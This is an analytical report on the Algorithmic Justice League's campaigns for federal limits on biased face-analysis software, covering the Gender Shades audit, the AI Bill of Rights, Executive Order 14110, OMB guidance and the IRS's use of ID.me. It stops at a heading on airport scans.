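# The Algorithmic Justice League's Advocacy on the AI Bill of Rights and Federal AI Rules

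## What the Algorithmic Justice League is and what it asks of Washington

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) is an American non-profit that campaigns against bias and other harm from artificial intelligence, above all from software that analyses human faces. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016, while a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It began with research on commercial products. Since 2019 it has also pressed Congress, the White House and federal agencies to put legal limits on face-analysis software, including the government's own use of it.

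In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a House committee that she founded AJL after software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In a 2023 TIME interview, *Joy Buolamwini*, she adds that her coursework projects at MIT had worked less well on her face than on those of lighter-skinned classmates. She began testing large technology companies' products to find out whether this was part of a pattern.

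The Algorithmic Justice League says it combines "art, research, policy guidance and media advocacy". The research consists mainly of audits, in which outsiders test a company's product and publish the results. The art includes a spoken-word piece, "AI, Ain't I A Woman?", which shows commercial software misreading the faces of Oprah Winfrey, Michelle Obama and Serena Williams. AJL also gathers accounts from people whom AI systems have harmed, and it gave its first $5,000 Gender Shades Justice Award to Robert Williams, whom police arrested after a false face match. Buolamwini told TIME that research alone had not been enough to reach the public. The evidence AJL brings to Washington is therefore uneven, with some peer-reviewed measurement and some testimony from people who chose to come forward.

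### The Gender Shades audit

AJL's best-known research is an audit of gender classifiers, programs that label a photographed face "male" or "female". The audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), first examined the benchmarks, the fixed sets of labelled pictures that developers use to measure accuracy. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one prominent benchmark, the US government's IJB-A, and 86.2% in another, Adience. A classifier could therefore do badly on darker faces with little effect on its overall score.

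So they built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because women held a large share of the seats and average skin tone differs so much between the African and Nordic ones. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They judged each person's sex by name, title and appearance, using only two categories because the products offered only two. The finished set was 46.4% darker-skinned and 44.6% female.

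In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, then counted the errors separately for each combination of sex and skin type. Results broken down by group like this are called disaggregated results, a term AJL has used in almost everything it has since asked of the government.

| Classifier, spring 2017 | Overall accuracy | Error: darker-skinned women | Error: darker-skinned men | Error: lighter-skinned women | Error: lighter-skinned men |
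|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini still uses Microsoft's row as her example. The classifier was 93.7% accurate on 1,270 faces, which means it made about 80 mistakes. It got about 56 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women wrong and none of the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the sample but accounted for some 70% of the errors. The overall score also depends heavily on who is in the sample. With the same four error rates but the population of IJB-A, where darker-skinned women are 4.4% of subjects and lighter-skinned men 59.4%, overall accuracy would be near 97.8%.

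To check whether lower-quality African portraits explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African pictures alone, which had good resolution and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on these pictures involved darker-skinned women. They were more cautious about the cause, writing that darker skin might not itself cause the errors but might go along with facial proportions or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

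These numbers describe three products as they stood in the spring of 2017. By 2019, AJL's own follow-up audit had found that the companies had improved their classifiers, though these still did worst on women of colour. The original audit tested how well the products guessed gender. It did not test face matching, which police use to look for suspects and which the paper left to future work.

### Three things software does with a face

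Face verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a face with a single record to check that a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner. Face identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database for the person a face belongs to, as when a photo service suggests names for the friends in a picture. Facial analysis estimates traits such as age or gender without identifying the person. For example, an advertising screen might classify a passer-by as a young woman and choose an advert to match.

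The first two differ partly in how many comparisons they make. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f* each time it compares them. Verification makes one comparison, while a search through *N* people makes *N*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in the search is $1-(1-f)^N$. With *f* at one in a million and a database of a million faces, that chance is about 63%. So an error rate that hardly matters for unlocking a phone can matter a great deal in a police search.

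The government uses both kinds of matching. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and other civil liberties groups contrasted the two in a letter that AJL did not sign. They wrote that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) verifies travellers at airport checkpoints, while immigration agents point a phone app called Mobile Fortify at people in the street to find out who they are.

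AJL calls all three tasks "facial recognition technologies". Buolamwini (2024) argues in *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that a law limited to matching would leave a loophole. She cites an investigation by the news site The Intercept, which alleged that IBM had worked with New York police on software for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. Such software could automate racial profiling without identifying anyone.

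That is a good reason for a broad definition in a statute, but the umbrella term also makes it easy to read the evidence too broadly. A gap in guessing gender does not establish a gap in matching faces, which needs its own tests. In the same testimony, Buolamwini cites 2023 results of such tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that evaluates face-matching algorithms. For the algorithm then at the top of NIST's list, West African women aged 65 and over were more than 3,000 times as likely to suffer a false match in one-to-one comparison as Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. The ratio is so large partly because the men's rate was almost zero, but the women's rate of 1.89% is not small, since it means 18,900 false matches per million comparisons. Some algorithms lower on the list did much better on the same women. The NIST results support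 the claim that matching errors fall unequally far more directly than *Gender Shades* does.

### From company pledges to Congress

AJL first sought voluntary commitments from companies. In late 2018, it and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology launched the Safe Face Pledge, which asked makers of facial analysis software to rule out lethal uses, address bias and be open about their sales. Very few signed, and several of the best-known vendors declined when asked directly. Buolamwini cited this failure to Congress as one of her reasons for wanting legislation, and AJL and Georgetown later ended the pledge. AJL has distrusted voluntary codes ever since. It objects that a company following its own AI ethics principles answers only to rules it has set for itself.

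She first testified on 22 May 2019, before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. She asked for a moratorium on police use of face recognition and other facial analysis until regulations drawn up with the affected communities were in place. For consumer products, she asked for explicit opt-in consent. She also wanted NIST to publish the make-up of its test sets and report results by combinations of traits, and she wanted legal protection for researchers who risk violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, when they audit commercial systems.

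The evidence on policing was too thin to fully support the request. Buolamwini told the committee about a Brown University student whom software had misidentified as a suspect in the Sri Lanka Easter bombings, a teenager who was suing Apple over a false accusation of theft, and the South Wales police in Britain, who reported a false-positive rate of 91% (the share of the system's alerts that were wrong, not of all the faces it scanned). None of these was a documented failure of an American police force's own system. She explained that American forces did not have to publish how well their systems performed, which is also an argument for her case. The arrests that AJL now cites, of Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, took place between 2019 and 2023.

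She also quoted *Gender Shades* data showing an error rate of up to 47% for women with the darkest skin, which is close to chance. Her testimony gives the rate for lighter-skinned men as no more than 0.08%, but *Gender Shades* reports 0.8%.

The committee was receptive, and Quartz (2019) reported that members of both parties took turns attacking law enforcement's use of the technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view in its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019), submitted to the same hearing. The statement accepts that Congress could do more to make government use fair and reliable, but calls bans and moratoriums "misguided", arguing that they would make the police less effective at protecting the public.

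### What kind of rule

A request to the federal government can lead to documents that differ in whom they bind and how easily they can be undone. A white paper sets out what an administration thinks should happen, but it binds nobody, and the next administration can ignore it. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It can use only powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, it affects private companies mostly indirectly, and a later president can revoke it. Guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how they may buy and use AI. Agencies have to follow it, but OMB can replace it. A statute must pass both houses of Congress and then needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. It can bind both agencies and companies, and it stays in force until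 Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

The agencies' own policies rank below all of these. TSA says it does not share travellers' face data with law enforcement, but Buolamwini warned in 2024 that without regulation such policies "can change at any time". Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a policy still applies. A Department of Homeland Security directive of September 2023 forbids officers to treat a face identification as the sole basis for enforcement action, but in November 2025 EPIC and its co-signatories had to ask the department whether that directive was still its policy.

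AJL has worked at every one of these levels. Its main federal steps between 2019 and 2025 were:

- 22 May 2019: Buolamwini testifies to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform.
- 26 June 2019: she testifies to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, in a second *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019).
- May 2020: with three academic co-authors, she proposes a new federal office to regulate facial recognition technologies.
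- January 2022: AJL campaigns against face scans for taxpayers at the Internal Revenue Service.
- June 2023: Buolamwini joins President Biden at a closed-door roundtable on AI.
- Summer 2023: AJL starts collecting travellers' reports of face scans at airports.
- 2 January 2024: with the law professor Barry Friedman, she criticises gaps in OMB's draft AI guidance in *The New York Times*.
- 8 March 2024: she submits testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights.
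- 29 July 2025: AJL publishes its airport report and urges TSA to halt the scans, as the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) records.

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) also lists a letter asking Congress to suspend the use of face recognition, but gives no date for it. More than 35 organisations joined the letter, so it is weak evidence of AJL's own influence.

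AJL repeatedly makes three demands. The first is protection from algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats or affects people in a legally protected group differently. AJL wants the government to put into practice the principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House white paper of October 2022, and wants agencies to prove that a system does not discriminate before they use it. The second is real consent to the use of biometric data, the measurements of face, voice or gait that can identify a person. AJL wants such use to be opt-in, with no penalty for people who refuse, and in *Comply To Fly?* Buolamwini, Raman and Dean apply this standard to any airport programme that Congress might approve. The third is a halt to government face recognition until Congress authorises it with safeguards, and Buolamwini has backed a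 moratorium bill by name.

The first and third demands are in tension. If the problem is unequal error rates, better software is a remedy, and a system that passed its tests could be put into use. The Algorithmic Justice League argues that this is not enough, because working only on data and code risks producing systems that are more accurate and therefore better suited to mass surveillance.

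## Protection from algorithmic discrimination: the AI Bill of Rights and the executive order

AJL ties its demand for protection from algorithmic discrimination to a text that the Biden administration published on 4 October 2022. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services:

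- Safe and effective systems: developers test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and accept that the right decision may be not to use it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: they check for unequal treatment and unequal results, before release and during use, and publish the findings where possible.
- Data privacy: they collect only the data a task needs and seek people's permission where they can.
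- Notice and explanation: people learn that a system is in use and why it contributed to the outcome they got.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people can opt out "where appropriate" and reach a human being who can correct a mistake.

The Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers systems that contribute to either unjustified different treatment or unjustified impacts, which are separate ideas in American law. Lending software that marks applicants down for being Black treats them differently, while software that marks down certain ZIP codes may reject far more Black applicants without ever recording anyone's race. The definition also covers software that only advises a human decision-maker, since the system need only contribute to the result. But a gap in outcomes is not enough by itself, because someone still has to judge whether the lender had a good reason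 for it. According to the Blueprint, such discrimination "may violate legal protections" depending on the circumstances, so the term is broader than what courts already forbid.

A long disclaimer greatly weakens this protection. The Blueprint is non-binding, is not government policy and creates no rights enforceable in court. It is not meant to limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, and it allows that the police may have reasons not to tell people about a system at all. For AJL this is a large exception. The Blueprint would not have given Robert Williams a legal claim over his wrongful arrest.

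### A welcome, and the charge that it was toothless

AJL responded to the Blueprint on the day it was published. In a post that Vox reproduced, AJL called it a tool for educating the agencies that protect civil rights, and asked lawmakers for policy "that puts this blueprint into law". The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* quotes AJL as calling the Blueprint "an encouraging step in the right direction".

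Two weeks later, the White House collected favourable comments in *What They Are Saying* (2022). It quotes civil rights groups such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and two trade associations for software companies, but not AJL. The praise shows that the principles had wide appeal, though the trade associations risked little by praising a paper that required nothing of their members.

Khari Johnson of Wired called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech". In a passage quoted by The Nexus of Privacy, Johnson argued that the document could change how people use algorithms only by influencing what government agencies bought and deployed, or by helping workers, parents and others ask hard questions. It had no power over the companies that shape the technology most.

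Johnson was plainly right about the companies, but the Blueprint was aimed mainly at the government, which is a very large customer and already enforces anti-discrimination law. The White House announced more than a dozen agency actions alongside it, including a plan for new rules on federal purchasing. Meredith Broussard, a data journalism professor at New York University, told Vox that financial discrimination was already illegal and that the job was to enforce existing law against automated mortgage systems. Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* found clear progress by agencies in finance, health care and hiring, with weaker work on educational access and worker surveillance. That is more than one would expect from a toothless document, though much of the work relied on powers the agencies already had, so the Blueprint may have coordinated their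 efforts more than it caused them.

### AJL's part in the Blueprint

Buolamwini took part in the consultation, but the record does not show that she or AJL shaped the result. In October 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy opened an inquiry into biometric technologies, with responses due by 15 January 2022. It asked how companies and agencies used these technologies, what rules applied and whom they might affect. The inquiry also covered software that infers mental and emotional states, which is consistent with AJL's view that rules should cover more than identification. The office received 130 responses and lists Buolamwini as a respondent under her own name, not AJL's.

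The office also met dozens of companies and civil society groups. Its list of them includes Upturn, EPIC, the Data & Society Research Institute and AJL's former partner at Georgetown Law, but not AJL. The Blueprint's endnotes cite neither AJL nor *Gender Shades*. For wrongful arrests, they cite reporting by The New York Times and Wired. Timnit Gebru, who wrote *Gender Shades* with Buolamwini, spoke at one of the office's six public panels, but as an independent scholar.

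AJL may still have had an indirect influence. The Blueprint recommends disparity testing, and *Gender Shades* did a lot to make such testing familiar. But the ideas were widely shared by then. In 2019, Vox had published a very similar AI bill of rights after asking ten experts what protections the public deserved, and the technology professor Kartik Hosanagar had proposed the main points of an "algorithmic bill of rights" in a book the same year.

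AJL's most direct access to the president came on 20 June 2023, at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco. The reporter Alex Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*, passed on the White House's list of those attending. Besides Biden, California's governor Gavin Newsom and the president's science adviser Arati Prabhakar, it names eight experts:

- Joy Buolamwini of AJL
- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology
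- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford
- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry
- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI
- Sal Khan of Khan Academy

Reporters entered at 1:12 pm and left five minutes later, after Biden's opening remarks, so the public has only the participants' accounts of the rest of the meeting. Two days later, in the Democracy Now! interview *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*, Buolamwini said she was hopeful because the conversation had centred on people already affected by AI, such as Williams. She was uneasy about the participants' enthusiasm for AI in schools because the companies behind some of the models would not disclose their training data. TIME reports that she raised the use of face recognition and biometrics in policing,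 education and health care.

In the same interview, she urged the administration to make the Blueprint binding through OMB and then push for a federal law. It is unknown whether she raised this with Biden in person. In KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, Harris recalled that she had discussed fairness, discrimination and false face matches, but said that the meeting "didn't focus on the specific regulatory proposals". His account makes it hard to trace any particular clause of the order Biden signed four months later to the meeting.

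### The August 2023 letter

The detailed requests came in Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023), dated 7 August. AJL signed it with Data & Society, EPIC, the campaign group Fight for the Future and Upturn, which works on technology and civil rights. Both named contacts are from Upturn, so Upturn probably led the work.

The groups first asked Biden to have agencies consider how to encourage or require companies to test their systems regularly for discrimination in areas that civil rights law covers. A company can't compare results by race unless it knows or can estimate each person's race, so the groups wanted companies to "collect, infer, and protect" sensitive demographic data for this purpose. That is in tension with AJL's campaign for consent and with the Blueprint's rule of collecting as little data as possible. Testers can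 manage the tension by keeping the data separate and using it only for testing, but the letter doesn't specify those safeguards.

The signatories also wanted companies to search for less discriminatory models, both before and after release. They were trying to close a gap in most audit proposals, which require a company to look for discrimination but often leave open what it must do if it finds any. The request relies on what researchers call model multiplicity, meaning that many different models can reach the same overall accuracy while making their mistakes on different people.

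Suppose a lender tests software on 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and two candidate models each make 100 mistakes. Both are 90% accurate. The first model makes 50 mistakes in each group, an error rate of 6.25% for A and 25% for B. The second makes 80 mistakes in A and 20 in B, so both groups have an error rate of 10%. In general, if $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two groups' error rates, every pair that satisfies

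$$0.8\,e_A + 0.2\,e_B = 0.10$$

gives the same 90% accuracy. Ordinary training aims to reduce total error, and it also involves arbitrary choices, such as the starting values and the order in which the model sees the examples. Unless the developer adds a further aim, nothing in that process favours the second model over the first. The lender could switch without losing any accuracy overall, although 30 more people in group A would now get a wrong answer.

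In a footnote, the signatories claim that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists". The papers they cite make a good case that such models are common, but a developer still has to find one. The measurements are also noisy. With only 200 people from group B, a measured error rate of 25% could easily be off by five points. If a company tried hundreds of models and kept the one with the smallest gap, that gap would be partly due to luck, so the company would need to check the model on fresh data.

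The request is stronger because existing guidance gave companies a reason not to look for less discriminatory algorithms. The letter quotes guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm it had considered during development. A company that never looked for one would have avoided this liability, an advantage that a duty to search would have removed.

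The groups proposed a technology office inside the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The department has long used undercover testers, for example sending Black and white people with similar finances to ask about the same flat, and the new office would have developed similar tests for software. The groups also wanted OMB to require federal agencies to test their own systems and to make sure that developers kept looking for fairer alternatives.

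### What the order and the OMB guidance granted

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. OMB followed on 28 March 2024 with its guidance, memorandum M-24-10.

| Request in the letter | Executive Order 14110 | OMB guidance of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular anti-discrimination testing by companies | Encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring bias checks on lending models; ordered guidance on tenant screening; no general duty | Covered AI used by federal agencies, not the private market |
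| Search for less discriminatory models | No duty to search and no working group to study the methods | Agencies had to reduce harmful disparities, but developers had no continuing duty to search |
| Testing office in the Justice Department | A meeting of the heads of federal civil rights offices, and better coordination; no new office | Not covered |
| Binding OMB rules on agencies' own AI | Ordered OMB to set minimum practices, drawing partly on the Blueprint | Required testing for disparities between demographic groups, with 1 December 2024 as the general deadline |

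The administration largely granted one of the letter's four requests, the one for OMB rules. The letter cannot have been the origin of those rules, because the White House had announced in May 2023 that OMB was preparing guidance, and the signatories noted that many civil rights groups had already asked for such guidance to put the Blueprint into practice. The signatories may have influenced the wording, but there is no public evidence that they did.

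The guidance turned part of the Blueprint into requirements for federal agencies. Where AI affected people's rights, an agency had to assess it in real conditions, look for significant differences in performance between groups and reduce those that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. An agency that could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination had to stop using the system for its decisions. This is close to the standard in Buolamwini's March 2024 testimony, that agencies should not use face recognition without "affirmative proof" that it will not perpetuate discrimination. But an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and the rules did not apply to national security systems.

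Buolamwini gave her first reaction to the order in Marketplace's *Biden’s executive order aims to limit the harms of AI*. She found it "quite comprehensive" and thought it would give Congress a roadmap, but she expected its value to depend on how agencies carried it out and whether civil rights groups had a say alongside technology companies. She mainly criticized it for doing too little on biometrics. She wanted a federal rule that nobody should have to submit face data to use a government service. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which also welcomed the order, had a similar complaint about discriminatory face recognition in policing.

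NetChoice, a trade association whose members include large technology platforms, called the order an "AI red-tape wish list" that would keep new companies out of the market. Asked about this, Buolamwini compared AI to cars, saying that manufacturers had resisted seat belts and that safety rules had not stopped innovation. Her comparison addresses the claim that regulation ends innovation, but not the narrower claim about new companies, since a fixed testing cost is a greater burden for a small firm than for Google. However, that objection barely applied to this order, which put no general testing duty on companies.

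On 2 January 2024, while OMB's guidance was still a draft, Buolamwini and Barry Friedman published their New York Times article on AI in law enforcement. They cited the arrests of Porcha Woodruff, Michael Oliver and Williams to argue that a police tool's mistakes can change a life. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police falsely accused her of carjacking, and Oliver lost his job. They concluded that declining to use a harmful system remains a realistic policy. OMB's final guidance accepted this principle by requiring agencies to stop using some systems, but because agencies could grant waivers, much of the decision stayed with those that wanted to use the systems.

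### After January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He also ordered OMB to revise its guidance, which OMB replaced on 3 April with memorandum M-25-21. For "high-impact" AI, the new memorandum kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal, and gave agencies a year to comply. It dropped the separate duties to test for disparities between demographic groups and to let people opt out where practicable. Agencies must still consider effects on civil rights, but they have much more freedom in how they measure them.

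The measures that survived were generally required by statute. A 2020 law required OMB to issue guidance on AI, and Congress later required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. The civil rights laws on jobs, housing and credit also stayed in force, though in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. This liability covers practices that harm a protected group without deliberately treating its members differently, which includes much of what the Blueprint calls algorithmic discrimination. The Blueprint itself was never binding, so it did not need to be revoked.

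The dispute then moved to the states. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 that defined algorithmic discrimination similarly to the Blueprint. The law firm Pillsbury recounts that in 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too onerous. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the order singles out Colorado's law and accuses states of making companies "embed ideological bias within models". ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that the order treats anti-discrimination laws as forcing changes to "truthful outputs".

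This objection fails for the kind of errors that *Gender Shades* measured. A classifier that labels a woman "male" produces a false output, and correcting it makes the system more truthful. The objection has more force where a prediction is accurate and groups differ in what it predicts, such as how often they repay loans. Forcing equal approval rates may then reduce accuracy. How often it does depends on how often developers can find the equally accurate alternatives that AJL and its co-signatories relied on.

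An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and ZwillGen notes that the state laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. Implementation has been slow. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that only the Justice Department had met the order's 11 March deadline, by setting up a task force to sue states. It also reported that Congress had a new bill to override state AI laws. As of late 2026, Congress has not enacted the Blueprint's protections.

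Buolamwini responded to the revocation at Duke University in February 2025. The Duke Chronicle's *AI researcher Joy Buolamwini discusses bias in facial recognition technologies* (2025) reports that she spoke of a need to "institutionalize protections", because a new administration can easily overturn policy that has no legislation behind it. AJL's position on overriding state laws is less clear. As of November 2025, AJL's list of its advocacy had no entry on the subject, the Blueprint or the executive order. The list also omits the August 2023 letter, so a missing entry is weak evidence that AJL took no position.

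## Consent to face scans: the tax agency and the airports

AJL's second demand would apply even to a face scan that worked equally well on everyone, because it concerns whether people can refuse. AJL does not offer a single definition of consent, but its testimony and reports ask for four things that an outsider could check:

- Clear notice: people learn before the scan that face recognition is in use and that they may decline.
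- A usable alternative: someone who declines still gets the service, without a much longer wait.
- No pressure: nobody in authority hurries, shames or threatens a person who hesitates.
- Control over stored data: people know what the agency and its contractors keep and for how long, and can get it deleted.

AJL wants face scans to be opt-in, so that they happen only if the person agrees. Under an opt-out rule, the scan goes ahead unless the person objects, so a traveller who misses the sign is scanned without having agreed.

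The condition on stored data is harder to check than it looks, because matching software does not compare photographs directly. It first turns each face into a faceprint, also called a template, which is a list of numbers describing the face. If $x$ is a stored faceprint and $y$ is a new one, a typical system declares a match when the two are close enough:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert < t$$

Here $t$ is a threshold that someone has to choose. Loosening it lets more impostors through, and tightening it turns away more honest people. The comparison does not need the original photo, so an agency that deletes the photo but keeps $x$ can still recognise the person next year. Buolamwini also cites computer scientists who reconstructed images of faces from templates. Buolamwini and colleagues point out that a promise to delete "facial data" may cover only the photo or both the photo and the template. Leaks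 are a practical worry because people cannot change their faces as they would a password. A 2019 security breach exposed pictures of 184,000 travellers from a Department of Homeland Security pilot.

### The IRS and ID.me

In November 2021 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, announced that taxpayers would have to prove their identity through a private company, ID.me, to use some IRS online services. The requirement was to take full effect in summer 2022. A new user would photograph an identity document and take a video selfie, and software would compare the two faces.

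In *The IRS Should Stop Using Facial Recognition*, a January 2022 article for The Atlantic, Buolamwini accused ID.me of describing its product misleadingly. A company white paper had acknowledged both one-to-one and one-to-many matching, but defined "facial recognition" as one-to-many matching only. That definition excluded comparing a person's selfie with their driving licence, even if a company did this for millions of people.

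In the article, Buolamwini also cites federal tests in which many one-to-one algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false match could let a thief into someone else's tax records. Wrongly rejecting a face locks out the rightful owner, and for this error she cites individual cases, such as a Colorado man who went months without unemployment benefits, in large part because of ID.me's technology. She also expects trouble for transgender people whose identity photos no longer resemble them. But she puts more weight on "the right not to use biometric technology at all", however accurate it is. She asks federal and state governments to immediately stop using ID.me for taxes and unemployment benefits.

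By then ID.me had already backtracked on its claim, made in a news release, that it did not use one-to-many face recognition, which it called "more complex and problematic". According to CyberScoop's *ID.me CEO backtracks on claims company doesn’t use powerful facial recognition tech*, an engineer warned colleagues in an internal message that they could not "keep doing one thing and saying another". On 26 January the chief executive, Blake Hall, admitted that ID.me searched each new selfie against a database of its own users' pictures.

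The search could catch fraud that a one-to-one check misses. A thief who puts his own photo on a forged licence passes a one-to-one check because the two faces match. Only a search through earlier selfies can reveal that the same face has already enrolled under another name. ID.me told CyberScoop that it flagged about 8 of every 10,000 attempts for review. If that rate held for the 20.9 million accounts it had screened, it flagged about 16,700 people, and outsiders could not tell how many of them were thieves. Hall apologised, and in Axios' *ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition* (2022) he defended the search as a key tool against fraud and said ID.me had disclosed it to its government partners.

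Telling the government about a database search does not notify the person whose face is searched. Someone who agreed to a check "comparable to taking a selfie to unlock a smartphone" had not agreed to a database search, so the system failed the notice condition regardless of how well it prevented fraud. EPIC's *Senators Urge FTC to Investigate ID.me’s Facial Recognition Claims* (2022) reports that four senators asked the Federal Trade Commission in May 2022 to investigate ID.me's statements as deceptive.

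### The campaign and the retreat

AJL campaigned alongside larger groups. Fight for the Future credits itself with leading the effort in *IRS drops plan to use facial recognition* (2022), and names AJL and EPIC among its partners in DumpID.me, a petition website. According to Metz's CNN report, *Activists pushed the IRS to drop facial recognition*, Buolamwini contributed the Atlantic article and sent the White House science office a heavily annotated copy of ID.me's white paper. Fifteen Republican senators wrote to the IRS with "deep concerns", and prominent Democrats objected too. With so many people involved, nobody can isolate AJL's share of the result.

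The IRS (2022) gave way on 7 February and announced that it would move away from third-party face recognition over the coming weeks. In a second statement, on 21 February, the IRS (2022) made a narrower change, keeping the face scan but offering taxpayers a live video interview as an alternative. It also required ID.me to delete new users' images and promised to erase the biometric data already collected. The agency hoped to introduce Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service, after the filing season.

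The IRS now offered an alternative to the face scan, but consent to a scan would still be weak if the alternative meant waiting for hours. The Markup's *Is the Face the Final Frontier of Privacy?* (2022) recounts that, before the change, the security writer Brian Krebs failed ID.me's automated check and faced a wait of three hours and 27 minutes for a video call. After the IRS retreated, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) warned that such delays could still push people towards the scan.

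### The case for the checks

Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security official, thought the IRS had panicked. In *Why you should want the IRS to use facial recognition technology*, a Volokh Conspiracy post that excerpts a Washington Post article, he argues that software now matches faces better than people do. He puts the best human "super-recognizers" at about 95% accuracy and ordinary people far lower. He adds that human checkers would probably be more biased, since people are bad at recognising faces from outside their own ethnic group. The IRS had still not opened some mail it received nearly two years earlier, and he argues that relying on human checkers would leave taxpayers waiting longer, paying more and less protected from identity theft.

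ITIF's *IRS Was Wrong to Give In to Hysteria* (2022) responds to the privacy objection. The IRS already gives contractors sensitive tax data under strict rules, with penalties for misuse, and the think tank saw no reason to treat selfies differently.

Baker is right that removing the software does not remove error or bias. Buolamwini's article does not compare the scan with the human check that would replace it. Face checks may also widen access. ID.me's spokesman told Metz that the company accepts people without a credit history, whom older online checks often excluded.

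There is little evidence on how much fraud the checks prevented, and Baker's excerpts give no figure. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, an independent adviser to the state's lawmakers, concluded that ID.me had helped pay unemployment benefits promptly and had probably reduced fraud during the pandemic. It still advised the legislature to pause and reconsider the scans once the emergency had passed, citing warnings about errors and racial bias. The checks also didn't stop all fraud. Federal prosecutors charged a New Jersey man who had got past ID.me and stolen nearly $1 million in benefits.

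All this is a good argument for offering the scan, which most people would probably accept to avoid a queue, but a weaker one for requiring it. A compulsory scan would have to stop enough more fraud than a well-staffed alternative to justify overriding people who object, and neither Baker nor ITIF shows that it would. In its comparison with other contractors, ITIF also overlooks the fact that a victim can replace a stolen password but not a face.

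### What the IRS kept

The IRS kept using both ID.me and selfies, though Buolamwini's 2024 testimony calls its plan "abortive". *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that the IRS still relied on ID.me alone for many applications, usually with biometric evidence such as a selfie. The IRS had set no performance goals for the company and had left ID.me's AI out of its official inventory. Nextgov's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025) adds that the IRS had tightened the privacy terms of its contracts in 2022 after the outside pressure, and had reviewed ID.me's code for deleting data. These changes may have protected more people than the IRS's more visible retreat from its plan.

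Collins (2026) reported in January that the IRS had given ID.me a new purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion through December 2030. In May, Politico's *IRS proposal would have company preserve biometric data longer* (2026) described internal documents proposing that ID.me keep face scans while an account is active and for 36 months after the account is deleted, to help investigators. If the IRS adopts the plan, it will undo the deletion rule of February 2022.

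The fraud problem behind the proposal is large. Biometric Update's *IRS proposal could turn taxpayer facial verification into long-term fraud database* cites an inspector general's finding that IRS filters flagged roughly 7.5 million returns for identity-theft screening in 2024 and 2025. But someone who gave a selfie to open an account did not agree to have it kept for years in an investigative database, and AJL would want the IRS to ask for consent again.

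### Scans at the airport

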